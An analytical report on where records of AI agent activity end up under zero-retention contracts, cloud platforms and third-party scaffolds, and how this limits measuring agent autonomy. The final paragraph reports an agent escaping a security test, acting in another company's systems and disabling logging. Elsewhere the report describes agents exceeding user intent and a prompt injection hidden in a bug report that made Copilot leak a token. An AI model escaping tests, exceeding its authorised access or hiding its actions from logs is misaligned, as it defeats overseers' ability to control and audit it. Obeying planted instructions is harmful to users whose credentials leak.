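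The privacy promise also depends on the automated reviewer's code. The reviewer has to read the text, so hiding the keys from staff helps only if that code doesn't pass the text on. Two remedies are confidential computing, in which hardware isolates data while a program works on it, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check which program is running. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes both for safety checks but lists several unsolved difficulties. These include software updates, because a customer has to check each new version, and appeals, presumably because the provider has to judge disputes over text it can't read.

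### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's system has a similar structure. Prompts and outputs go to storage in the customer's own cloud account, where the customer sets the access rules, keeps an audit log and encrypts the data with its own keys. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The customer pays for the storage, but Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS itself.

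Customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, as The Stack noted when Anthropic announced the system. Those systems analyse a rolling window of recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. They can also detect agents that go beyond their users' intentions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

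When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects it from the company's storage or through an API, then investigates. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers.

A customer can choose its own storage, its own keys or fully automated review without choosing all three, so two businesses that both "use EFS" may leave different records with Anthropic.

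OpenAI says it receives the category and severity of alerts. Anthropic says flags go directly to the customer, but doesn't say in its announcement whether it also keeps a count. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps all the data in its environment, so Anthropic may learn even less.

### Five requests from a stolen account

OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters an example of requests that look harmless until someone puts them together. In her example, a person asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

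Suppose a thief steals a key to a bank's API account and uses an agent to prepare an attack on another company. Over ten days the agent makes five requests:

1. It asks for the known weaknesses of an old file-sharing program.
2. It asks how businesses usually set up remote access for their staff.
3. It asks what a certain security product records.
4. It asks the model to sort a list of employees by department.
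5. It asks for a script that compresses a large folder and uploads it.

The bank's own security team might make any of these requests, so a check that examines them separately will probably let them all through.

With default logging, the provider has all five texts on the eleventh day. An automated system can compare them, and an approved reviewer can read them if the system flags them. The time for comparing all five is limited, because the provider deletes the first text after 30 days, before the others.

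With plain ZDR, the provider has five entries showing the account, time, model and token count, and the results of five checks that found nothing. Requests at three in the morning might arouse suspicion, but the entries wouldn't show what the agent was doing. The bank could reconstruct the sequence only if the requests had passed through a gateway that logged them, and a thief with a stolen key may well have bypassed it.

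Both Private Safety Processing and EFS would store the five texts under the bank's control and have software read them together. If the software detected the pattern, the bank would receive an alert, find requests that none of its staff had made and cancel the key. The table compares the arrangements for a bank that buys directly from the developer.

| Arrangement | Where the texts are on day 11 | What the developer's staff can learn | Who can reconstruct the sequence |
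|---|---|---|---|
| Default 30-day log | Developer's servers | The full text, if a reviewer has permission to open it | Developer, until the texts expire |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Developer's servers, but only if a feature stored them as application state | Account, times, token counts and results of single-request checks | Customer, if it has stored copies |
| Plain ZDR | Customer's own logs, if it kept any | Account, times, token counts and results of single-request checks | Customer, if it kept logs |
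| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The same as under plain ZDR, plus the alert's category and severity | Customer |
| EFS with customer storage and fully automated review | Customer's cloud account | Metadata and results of single-request checks; the alert goes to the customer | Customer |

The bank can interpret the alert better than the developer can. If the bank's own security team had made the five requests in an authorised test, someone there could confirm this within minutes, whereas a developer that knew only "cyber misuse, high severity" would have to guess.

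This advantage disappears if the customer is responsible for the attack. A dishonest company could ignore the alert or give a false explanation, and the developer's staff would have no text to challenge it with. The developer could still suspend the account if it learned of the alert. Both companies offer these arrangements only to eligible customers, which only reduces the risk. Gogia says zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

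Attacks that use several customers' accounts are harder still to detect. If the thief had stolen keys from five banks and made one request with each, each bank's storage would contain a single harmless text. OpenAI wants to detect coordination across accounts, and Anthropic wants to correlate data across them, but neither company explains in its announcements whether the software can compare different customers' texts.

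### How much traffic has zero retention

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the share of its traffic under ZDR. Both could calculate it from their metadata and each project's retention setting without reading any prompts, so privacy does not prevent them from publishing it.

Their publications give only a rough idea of who the customers are. Anthropic's discussions about EFS included a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Some of them may not have had ZDR, and a large company may send little traffic.

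OpenAI customers who want to keep their data in a region outside the United States, such as Japan, India or the United Kingdom, generally need approval for Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR. Companies outside the United States are therefore probably over-represented in the text missing from OpenAI's logs, as are regulated industries. This doesn't show whether their agents are more or less autonomous than average.

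The share has probably also changed during 2026, which makes trends harder to follow. From June, ZDR customers had to accept storage to use Anthropic's best public model, but from September eligible customers could use it without storage. Anthropic's store of text from its most capable models may therefore have grown over the summer and shrunk in the autumn, even if nobody changed how they used agents. Anthropic also introduced the June rule for safety work, not for research on usage, so it isn't necessarily allowed to analyse the stored text for other purposes.

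### Alerts and statistics

Private Safety Processing and EFS both let software read a series of requests together, which plain ZDR does not. Measuring autonomy also requires this. But OpenAI and Anthropic built these systems to report suspected misuse and agents that exceed their instructions, and neither category corresponds to how independently an agent works.

An agent that spends eight hours reconciling a bank's accounts unsupervised is highly autonomous, but it should produce no alert if it does what the bank asked. A person who types a few questions about making a biological weapon may produce one immediately, without using an agent. Even a count of agents that exceeded their instructions would leave out all the autonomous agents that followed them.

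Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs in a month and trigger three alerts. The next month, the company stops requiring human approval for half of the runs. The number of alerts, the only figure that leaves the system, falls to two even though the agents have much more autonomy. The number could also change because the developer adjusted its classifiers or gained customers.

A useful statistic would have to include the runs that caused no alert. The software that looks for misuse could in principle measure those runs without revealing any text, but OpenAI and Anthropic have described it only as a source of alerts.

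## Models sold through cloud platforms

Under ZDR, a developer's servers process a customer's text and then discard it. When a customer buys the same model through a cloud company, the text may never reach the developer. The cloud company runs its own copy of the model and keeps whatever records its rules allow.

### How Amazon Bedrock runs another company's model

On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs each developer's models in what it calls a deployment account. The Bedrock team owns these accounts, one for each developer in each region where Bedrock operates. The developer delivers its model and the software that runs it, and AWS copies both into the account. The developer can't log in to the account, so it can't read the logs there.

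When a customer's agent sends a request, Bedrock checks the customer's AWS credentials, passes the text to its copy of the model, returns the answer and counts the tokens. The model's developer takes no part in these steps.

This applies even when the developer also made the scaffold. Claude Code, for example, can send its requests to Claude on Bedrock or on Google's cloud. Anthropic says it then follows the retention setting of the customer's cloud environment, and any stored text stays with the cloud company.

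### What the retention modes allow

AWS's *Data retention* describes the modes that determine what happens to prompts and outputs on Bedrock. A customer can choose a mode for its whole account in a region or for a single project, and the project's mode takes priority. If the customer hasn't chosen a mode, the model's default applies.

| Mode | What AWS may keep | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
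| "none" | No prompts or outputs in lasting storage | Nothing |
| "default" | Whatever the model's terms require, which may include text for preventing abuse | Nothing |
| "aws_review" | Prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, which AWS staff may read if the model's developer requires human review | Nothing |
| "provider_data_share", June 2026 | Prompts and outputs | Prompts and outputs |
| "provider_data_share", November 2026 | The same as under "aws_review" | Nothing |

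The mode sets the maximum storage and review that the customer permits, and each model has its own minimum requirement. Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't require storage, so AWS keeps none of its text even in a project that allows human review. Claude Fable 5.2 requires storage, so AWS blocks requests to it from a project in the "none" mode. To work out what AWS holds, an analyst would therefore need to know both the customer's mode and which models the customer used.

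A customer can also wrongly assume that AWS has kept no data. Under the "default" setting, the customer's software can ask Bedrock's Responses interface not to store an answer, but with some models AWS may still keep the text for safety review, and the customer can't retrieve it. Only the "none" setting guarantees that AWS keeps nothing.

### How the boundary moved in 2026

Until June 2026, no developer received the text that customers sent to its models on Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that customers relied on this guarantee, which had helped Bedrock pass their legal and security reviews.

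AWS launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both models accepted only the "provider_data_share" mode, which AWS defined at the time as permission to keep customers' data and share it with the developer. AWS warned customers that their data would "leave AWS’s data and security boundary".

The security researcher Chris Farris, in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, objected that this turned Bedrock into Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". That is fair as a description of where the records went, because for these two models Anthropic received Bedrock customers' text as well as its direct customers'.

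The rule also affected which customers would appear in Anthropic's records. InfoQ quotes a German user who called the rule a deal breaker, and another user who could not legally share health data without a contract covering Anthropic as well as AWS. Organisations like these would have stayed on older models, so the text that reached Anthropic would have come disproportionately from customers with fewer legal constraints.

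Some companies may not have noticed that their data could now leave AWS. CloudTrail, the log where customers can track changes to their accounts, recorded the new retention setting under a different source name from ordinary Bedrock activity. According to InfoQ, security tools that monitored only the old name would have missed the change.

Access lasted three days. On June 12, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control directive.

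The rule on sharing had changed too by the time Fable 5.1 came out, around September 1. AWS's launch announcement, reprinted in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, required the "aws_review" mode, under which Amazon's staff, rather than Anthropic's, would carry out any human review and the text would stay within AWS.

AWS's current documentation also applies the new rule to the original Fable 5. It mentions Fable 5.2, so it dates from November 9 or later. It describes "provider_data_share" as a legacy mode and states that Bedrock doesn't share content with developers. Customers who chose the mode in June can leave it on, but it no longer sends their text to Anthropic.

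According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS promises zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until December 31, 2026, to customers eligible for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. After that, AWS will keep all of these customers' traffic to the two models for up to 30 days. It plans to let them use their own storage and encryption keys.

### Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Google's Agent Platform works the same way as Bedrock. Customers must allow storage before they can use a Covered Model such as Fable 5, and the stored text stays in Google's cloud.

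On Microsoft Foundry, retention is set for each Azure subscription, the account unit Microsoft uses for billing and access. A company with ZDR has to create a second subscription to use a Covered Model. Anthropic says that stored text stays with the cloud company on Amazon's and Google's platforms, but it doesn't say where text is stored on Foundry.

Claude Platform on AWS is easy to confuse with Claude on Bedrock, but its records go to Anthropic, which handles the stored data with the same settings and controls as in its direct API. If two companies say they use Claude through AWS, Anthropic could hold a month of text from the one using Claude Platform and none from the one using Bedrock.

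OpenAI also sells its models through other companies' clouds. Microsoft has long run them on Azure without sharing customers' prompts with OpenAI, and does its own checks for abuse. On Bedrock, AWS keeps text from OpenAI's proprietary models for up to 30 days if its classifiers flag it. Eligible customers can ask AWS to keep none of it. This retention rule doesn't apply to OpenAI's open-weight models.

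This makes AWS's records hard to compare across models. Suppose a bank uses three models on Bedrock for the same kind of agent, without an exemption. AWS could hold a month of full text from Fable 5.1, only the suspicious requests from OpenAI's proprietary model, and nothing from Opus 4.8. If AWS compared the stored text, OpenAI's model would look much more prone to misuse than Fable, only because AWS had discarded the ordinary requests to OpenAI's model.

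### What reaches the developer

AWS currently rules out sharing content with developers, but its documentation doesn't mention statistics. AWS could tell Anthropic how many tokens each customer used, or how many requests its classifiers flagged, without sharing any prompts. It is unclear whether AWS does this.

Anthropic almost certainly receives some data on sales through cloud platforms. Its IPO prospectus, as quoted in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), describes direct contracts with the customers who buy through clouds. Anthropic also reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over the year to September 30, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). That figure would be hard to compile without knowing what individual cloud customers had spent.

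A developer can roughly estimate token use from a customer's spending if it also knows which models the customer used and at what price, but token counts are a poor measure of autonomy.

Anthropic also has some information about which cloud customers have the strictest privacy terms. When an AWS customer asks for zero data retention on a model that normally requires storage, AWS decides in coordination with the model's developer, separately for each account and model. Anthropic could therefore count these exemptions, even though it can't read the text they cover.

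Classifier results would be more useful than sales figures, because they come from the content of requests. But Anthropic's Economic Index leaves out traffic from cloud customers, which suggests that Anthropic has no such results for them or isn't free to use them. This is only weak evidence, since Anthropic may have preferred to study data it could process in one consistent way.

### How much of Anthropic's revenue comes through clouds

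The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through Amazon's and Google's clouds rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, takes these figures from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters obtained in September.

Anthropic filed the public version, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. Press reports on that version repeat two of the three figures. *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 11% for 2023, and *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) gives 47% for 2025.

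The share for 2026 was 48%, but reports differ on which months it covers. McEachran gives the period as January through September, and EconoTimes gives it as the first half of the year. The first half is more likely, because the filing's revenue figures also cover the six months to June 30.

The share may appear to have levelled off partly because its definition changed. According to 星島日報's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026), the 2025 figure covers Amazon and Google, and the 2026 figure also includes Microsoft. If sales through Microsoft were more than about 1% of Anthropic's revenue, the combined share of Amazon and Google fell slightly.

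Cloud sales still rose in dollar terms, from about $2.16 billion in all of 2025 to about $7.8 billion (48% of $16.3 billion) in the first half of 2026.

The percentages also depend on how Anthropic counts revenue. It counts everything the customer pays and records the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost. In 2025 that cut was about $351 million, or 16 cents for each dollar of cloud sales. If Anthropic had counted only what it received after fees, the cloud share for 2025 would have been about 43% instead of 47%. 龙 reports that OpenAI has criticised Anthropic's method for inflating its revenue. A comparison of the two companies' cloud shares would have to correct for the accounting method.

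### Why a share of revenue is not a share of runs

Anthropic could lack records of much more or much less than 48% of its agents' work, because revenue per run can differ between channels.

Suppose 48% of the revenue from agents comes through clouds. If the average cloud run costs three times as much as the average direct run, perhaps because large companies give their agents longer tasks or use more expensive models, clouds account for only 24% of runs. If the average direct run costs three times as much as the average cloud run, the cloud share is 73%. Nobody outside these companies knows which case is closer to the truth.

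Revenue also comes from uses other than agents, such as chat and software that sends the model a document to summarize. The share that comes from agents may well differ between cloud customers and direct ones.

Subscriptions make the calculation even harder, because a person who runs Claude Code all day may pay the same monthly fee as someone on the same plan who asks one question a week. Franzen reports that usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If all cloud sales were usage-based, clouds accounted for 60% of usage-based revenue (48 ÷ 80), which is a better guide than 48% to the share of API traffic that passed through them. But that assumption may be wrong, and the 60% still measures revenue rather than runs.

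The revenue figure also covers sales through cloud marketplaces, where customers can pay for services the cloud company doesn't run. If the 48% includes Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic holds the records for part of it.

According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, Bedrock charges for the model appear on the customer's AWS bill under the developer's name. The invoice would therefore list "Anthropic", although AWS processed every request and Anthropic received none of the text. The customer may have a contract with one company and invoices from another, and may find that only its own logs contain the full record.

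To find out who holds a deployment's records, an outsider would have to ask who operates the servers and which model and retention setting the customer uses, none of which appears in a prospectus.

### Products with a model inside

Many people use Claude without buying it from Anthropic or a cloud company. Software firms embed it in their own products, define tools for it and build agents around their customers' data, as Sacra describes. The large cloud companies Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

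Suppose an accounting firm subscribes to a program that checks invoices and pays the ones that look correct. The program's maker runs Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and the accounting firm may not know that it is using Claude. The firm knows which payments its staff reviewed. The program's maker has the approval settings and a history of every run, and AWS has the account, the times and the token counts. Anthropic may know only that the program's maker spent $200,000 in a given month.

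If the maker bought directly from Anthropic instead, Anthropic would receive the text but might still misjudge how many people were involved. The program could have ten thousand users who all reach the model through one API account. A use found only in this program would then count as coming from one customer, so a study like Anthropic's would leave it out of the published clusters.

One firm can also greatly affect the totals. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or roughly $550 million each. If a customer of that size moved its traffic from Anthropic's API to a cloud, Anthropic's records would change sharply, though the product's users might not notice. According to McEachran, no customer supplied more than 10% by 2026, so this risk has lessened.

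Unauthorised resale also obscures who is using a model. Some resellers pool accounts, including stolen ones, and sell access to people who want a lower price or whom the developer has refused to serve. The developer may receive all the text but attribute it to the wrong person or country. If the reseller spreads one buyer's requests over many accounts, a single run looks like fragments of several. The reseller can log everything that passes through and may substitute a cheaper model without telling the buyer. Estimates of this trade are unreliable because the people in it have strong reasons to hide it.

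### What the cloud company could measure

AWS hosts models from several developers, so it can observe some usage that no single developer can. Suppose an agent sends ten requests to Claude to plan its work and fifty to one of OpenAI's open-weight models for the routine steps. If both models ran on Bedrock, AWS would process all sixty requests. If the customer instead used Claude through Anthropic's own API and ran the other model on the customer's own hardware, Anthropic would receive only the ten planning requests, with unexplained gaps between them.

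The cloud company may also record what the agent does, because many businesses keep their databases and servers in the same cloud where they run the model. If an agent on Bedrock deletes a server that the customer rents from AWS, CloudTrail can log the deletion while Bedrock counts the tokens of the request that led to it. Combining the two records would show that the deletion took place, which Anthropic often can't establish from a tool call alone. They wouldn't necessarily show whether anyone had approved it.

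AWS has promised not to look at most of its customers' text on Bedrock. It runs the service on a principle of "zero operator access", which means that its own staff should not be able to reach that text. It makes exceptions for detecting abuse and child sexual abuse material, but only for particular models and kinds of content. Under the "none" mode, it has no stored text to review. Where it does store text, the purpose is to detect abuse, which would not obviously cover a study of how independently agents work.

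Even when its automated checks find a possible violation, AWS may have to ask the customer what happened, just as a developer may when its customer has ZDR. AWS emails questions to the address on the account and can suspend a customer who doesn't answer.

AWS could publish some figures without reading any text. It could use metadata to count the requests and tokens for every model on Bedrock, and the accounts that use more than one developer's models. Software could also compute statistics as the text passes through, such as the share of requests that contain tool results. Zero operator access restricts people rather than programs, so it might allow this, but customers' contracts might not.

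The developers might also object. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic in AI models, and the prospectus warns that they can see its prices and commercial terms and may favour their own products. A cloud company that studied how customers use Claude agents would be studying a competitor's business, so Anthropic would have good reason to restrict such studies in its contracts. An independent body could receive the same statistics from all three clouds without gaining a commercial advantage, but it would need both the clouds and the developers to agree.

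## Agent software built by other companies

A developer that sells its model directly, with ordinary logging, receives every request a customer sends but may still know little about the agent behind those requests. If another company wrote the scaffold, that company's software selects what to send, runs the tools and stores the history that links the requests into a run. Anthropic therefore studied API tool calls individually.

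### What happens between two requests

OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a convenient example of a scaffold because OpenAI publishes its code. The command-line version runs on the programmer's own machine. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), it works with any model behind a compatible interface, so it could also serve as a third-party scaffold for other developers' models.

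*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the context that Codex assembles for the first request: standing instructions, a list of tools, a message about which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, the current folder, and finally the user's prompt. Codex then runs the usual loop, adding each tool call and its result to the end of the context. A single user prompt can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a final message.

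Only one of the steps in the table below has to happen on the developer's servers.

| Step | Where it happens | What the model's developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble the context | Scaffold | The finished prompt, but not the files or messages the scaffold left out |
| Call the model | Developer's servers | The full request and answer |
| Check permission | Scaffold, sometimes with a person | Perhaps the rule, but usually not the decision |
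| Run the tool | Usually the user's machine or another company's server | Whatever result the scaffold sends back |
| Take effect in the world | A database, website, bank or mailbox | Only what the result happens to mention |
| Review the finished work | Customer's staff | Nothing, unless someone returns the work to the agent |

Codex puts its approval rules in the prompt, and if the user changes them during a conversation, it adds a message with the new rules. The developer, or anyone else who can read the request, can therefore tell whether the agent had to ask before running a command.

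The text rarely shows when a person approves an individual command. Refusals are easier for an analyst to find, because the scaffold normally has to tell the model that the command did not run.

The result of a tool call is also weak evidence of what the agent changed. Kovrr, which sells AI security software, tested the telemetry of five coding agents. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a complete log of a command and its output records only an attempt. The system the agent acted on determines whether the agent had permission and whether anything changed.

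Kovrr gives the example of RoguePilot, an attack that Orca Security disclosed in February 2026. An attacker hid an instruction in a bug report on GitHub. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot followed it, opened a prepared code change and leaked an access token. Copilot's log of that step would show an ordinary completed tool call, and the theft would be apparent only from what happened next.

### Joining requests into runs

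Requests from thousands of agents reach a developer mixed together, and each request is usually complete in itself. OpenAI's interface lets software link requests into a chain by referring to the previous response, but OpenAI has to store data for this to work. When Bolin wrote, Codex did not use this option, mainly to keep every request independent and to support ZDR. As a result, requests from customers without ZDR also lacked this useful link.

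The account key is the simplest substitute, and the developer has it even under ZDR, but one key can serve many people. Suppose a help-desk product uses a single key for 500 businesses, whose agents each work for a few minutes at a time. The requests never stop, so an analyst who grouped them by key would see what looked like one agent working for weeks. One agent can also look like two if it uses one key for its main work and another for its subagents.

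Repeated context is better evidence. In Codex, each prompt begins with the exact text of the previous one, and providers already compare the beginnings of prompts to reuse earlier computation. They could use the same comparison to put requests in order. The match has to extend past the standing instructions, because those are the same for every user of the scaffold.

This method fails when the beginning of a conversation changes. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. OpenAI could connect the two versions because its servers produce the replacement. That would be harder if a scaffold used another company's model to write the summary. Subagents cause a similar problem, since they usually start with a fresh context and may work in parallel. A run with one compaction and three subagents could look like five separate conversations.

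Grouping by account key joins different people's runs and makes agents appear to work for longer than they do, while matching contexts splits runs and makes them appear shorter. Because these errors go in opposite directions, a developer could publish both results as a rough range, though a run that uses several keys or repeats the same text would still cause errors.

Scaffold makers could avoid the guesswork by sending a session identifier with each request, but doing so is optional, and they don't all mean the same thing by "session". In Copilot's telemetry from the VS Code editor, the session identifier marks an editor window, and a separate identifier marks the conversation. A programmer who keeps the window open all week could complete fifty unrelated tasks under one session identifier.

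### One run with forty model calls

Even a perfect identifier would help a developer only with the requests it receives, and scaffolds can use several developers' models in one run. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to move a payroll program to a new database. She turns on automatic approval at 1 p.m. and goes to a meeting. The agent works for three hours and makes 40 model calls:

- From 1:00 to 1:40, it makes 12 calls to developer A's API to plan the work.
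- From 1:40 to 3:15, it makes 18 calls to developer B's model, which runs on a cloud platform, to write the code.
- From 3:15 to 4:00, it makes 10 calls to an open-weight model on her own computer to run tests and fix small errors.

| Party | What it holds | What it could report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 12 requests over 40 minutes | One run of about 40 minutes, or a dozen separate actions |
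| Cloud company | 18 requests over 95 minutes | One run of about 95 minutes, or 18 requests |
| Developer B | At most, sales or usage totals from the cloud company | Revenue or tokens |
| Developer of the open-weight model | Nothing, because the model runs locally | Nothing |
| Programmer's local model server | 10 requests over 45 minutes, if it keeps a log | One run of about 45 minutes |
| Scaffold | All 40 calls, the tool calls and the approval setting | One run of three hours |

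A researcher who added up the reports from developer A, the cloud company and the local server would count this one run as three. The total of 180 minutes would be right, but the average run would appear to last 60 minutes and the longest 95. Combining partial records can therefore give a good estimate of how much work agents do but a bad estimate of how long they work alone.

No single model provider would record three hours of autonomous work. Requests to developer A stop at 1:40, which could mean that the agent finished, the programmer took over or the scaffold changed models. If the agent returned to developer A's model for a final check at 3:55, the requests would span almost three hours. But they would include a gap of more than two hours, which would look the same if the programmer had gone to lunch and come back with a new question.

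The text of the requests could reveal more than their times. Codex lets a user change models during a conversation. If a scaffold passes on the whole history when the model changes, the first request the cloud company receives contains the 12 rounds with developer A, and the first request to the local model contains all 30 earlier rounds. The fullest text is then on the programmer's own computer, which no provider can reach. If the scaffold instead gives each new model a short brief, each party's text covers only its own part.

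The scaffold's log also wouldn't show any review after the run. The programmer might spend an hour after 4 p.m. checking the new code before anyone uses it. The run would still have been autonomous for three hours, but a study of how much human control the company kept would need to include that hour. The company or the website that hosts its code might have the only record of it.

### Who keeps the full log

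GitHub Copilot leaves the fullest record with the customer. According to VS Code's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry*, Copilot can export each run as one record that includes its model calls, tool calls and subagents. It can also export events that record whether the user accepted or rejected each edit and how much of the agent's code survived later changes.

The customer has to turn on the export and set up somewhere to receive it. By default, the export leaves out prompts, responses and the details of tool calls, according to GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring*. GitHub also offers companies an audit log, but Kovrr cites an independent analysis that found no prompts, responses or local tool calls in it. A company that relied on the audit log alone couldn't reconstruct what its agents did on employees' computers.

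Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, can compare models better than most developers can, because its customers can use several. It also publishes some figures. InfoQ (2026) reports that in March 2025, 2.5 times as many people used Cursor's autocomplete as used its agents, but by the spring of 2026, twice as many used agents as autocomplete. Autonomous agents running in the cloud wrote 35% of the code changes that Cursor's own engineers merged.

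The first figure measures how popular agents have become, not how independently each one works. It counts a person who approves every step the same as one who leaves the agent running alone all night. The 35% is closer to a measure of autonomy, but a company that sells agents probably uses them more than its customers do.

Cursor has also published results for conversations with its cloud agents in June 2026. About a third of one-turn conversations led to a pull request (a proposed code change), compared with more than four in five conversations with at least 12 turns. The share of pull requests that people merged fell from 67% to 59% as conversations grew longer. Multiplying these rates gives about 22 merged changes for every 100 one-turn conversations and at least 47 for every 100 of the longest.

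If each turn begins with a message from a person, the longest conversations involved the most human direction. The agents may have succeeded more often in them because people corrected their work, or because people kept going only when the work looked promising. The one-turn conversations that produced a merged change are better examples of autonomy, but the figures don't show how long the agents worked on them.

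In the same data, the top 10% of users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens. If a few of them moved to another scaffold, Cursor's per-token averages could change a lot while its per-user averages barely changed.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run themselves, so its full logs normally stay with each user rather than with a company like Cursor. One user, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had it write code, review documents, reorganise files and summarise text. This mix of tasks would be hard to study from a coding product's records.

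### Limits on outside scaffolds under Claude subscriptions

Many people ran OpenClaw on a Claude subscription, which cost them far less than paying for each request. On April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plan's limits for OpenClaw and said it would extend the rule to all third-party scaffolds. Subscribers could keep using OpenClaw if they paid separately. The Next Web (2026) reports that some faced costs up to 50 times higher.

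Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* reports that Anthropic's email to users mentioned limited capacity and priority for its own products. Anthropic may also have been concerned about its usage records. *The End of the Claude Subscription Hack*, a newsletter article, reports that Claude Code sends Anthropic telemetry for debugging, rate limits and safety, while outside scaffolds omit or imitate it. If so, Anthropic could have mistaken some OpenClaw sessions for Claude Code sessions. The newsletter's account is secondhand and is only weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

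Anthropic partly reversed the rule in May by giving subscribers a separate monthly credit for outside scaffolds, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Zed (2026), whose code editor can run Claude Code, told users that billing would split into two pools from June 15. One would cover Anthropic's own tools, such as chat and Claude Code at the command line, and the other would cover third-party tools and anything built with Anthropic's agent software kit.

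Separate billing lets Anthropic roughly distinguish use of outside scaffolds from use of its own. But Claude Code also counts towards the second pool if a person uses it through Zed or starts it from a script with the command "claude -p". An increase in the second pool could therefore mean that more people had adopted OpenClaw or that more had automated Claude Code.

The price changes may also have affected who appears in Anthropic's records. The Forrester analyst's costs rose to between $25 and $50 a day, which the analyst considered unacceptable. People who run agents for hours have the most reason to switch to a cheaper model when they pay per request. If many of them left, Anthropic's figures would show less autonomous use, even if their agents worked just as independently on another model.

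### Common trace formats

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and its maintainers are extending it to AI agents. It records an agent's run as a trace, which is a tree of timed steps. One example trace in VS Code's documentation lasts about 15 seconds and contains a three-second model call, two tool runs and a four-second model call. If the agent starts a subagent, the subagent's steps appear under the tool call that started it, so parallel work stays in the same trace.

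The main coding agents support the standard to different degrees. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, in May 2026 Copilot in VS Code exported full traces, Codex exported events and totals, and Claude Code exported events and totals, plus traces in a test version. A company can use AWS's *Coding Agent Insights* to combine the data from all three, including approvals, in its own cloud account.

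If the scaffold in the payroll example exported a full trace, the programmer's employer would have a single record of the whole three-hour run, whichever models the agent used. Developers A and B would learn nothing more, because the trace goes to a collector that the customer chooses. A common format solves the session-linking problem for customers, but it solves it for a model's developer only if customers share their traces with that developer.

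The format is also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* marks its rules for agents as "Development" and calls for a conversation identifier only when one is available. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the rules had no official release as of August 21, 2026.

When Kovrr ran the same task on five coding agents, the share of fields with standard names in the agents' records ranged from 5% to 100%. An analyst who searched for the standard name for token counts would get no results from some agents, and no error message. The test covered only six sessions, and Kovrr sells a product that combines such records, but the differences in field names are easy to check.

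None of the 67 standard fields Kovrr examined records a human decision, which is a more serious gap for measuring autonomy. Four of the five agents added their own field for approvals, and Google's Gemini CLI distinguished a person's approval from an automatic one. Copilot's command-line agent followed the standard most closely and recorded no approvals. VS Code's current documentation lists permissions among the contents of Copilot's traces, so this may have changed since the test in August.

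An analyst who kept only the standard fields could therefore measure how long the payroll agent ran and count its tool calls, but couldn't tell whether the programmer had approved the calls. Adding a few fields to the standard to record who or what made each decision, when, and under which rule would fix this.

All of this works only if the scaffold exports telemetry, and often only if the user leaves the export on. Each agent in Kovrr's test read its telemetry settings from the user's own files or from environment variables, which the user can set outside the program. If someone turns the export off, the collector receives nothing, just as it would if nobody had used the agent.

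Employers have some power to prevent this. In July, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (2026) announced that a company's central settings would override both user settings and environment variables. But according to VS Code's documentation, environment variables can still override the central settings in the Copilot Chat extension. An employer that wants complete records would have to test which settings take precedence on its own computers.

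The agent itself might interfere with the records. Kovrr's test didn't cover this, but its report describes a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from an internal security test and operated inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, used an option that turned logging off when it joined the company's internal network, and kept its working data in memory rather than on disk. In such cases, logs from systems the agent doesn't control are better evidence.

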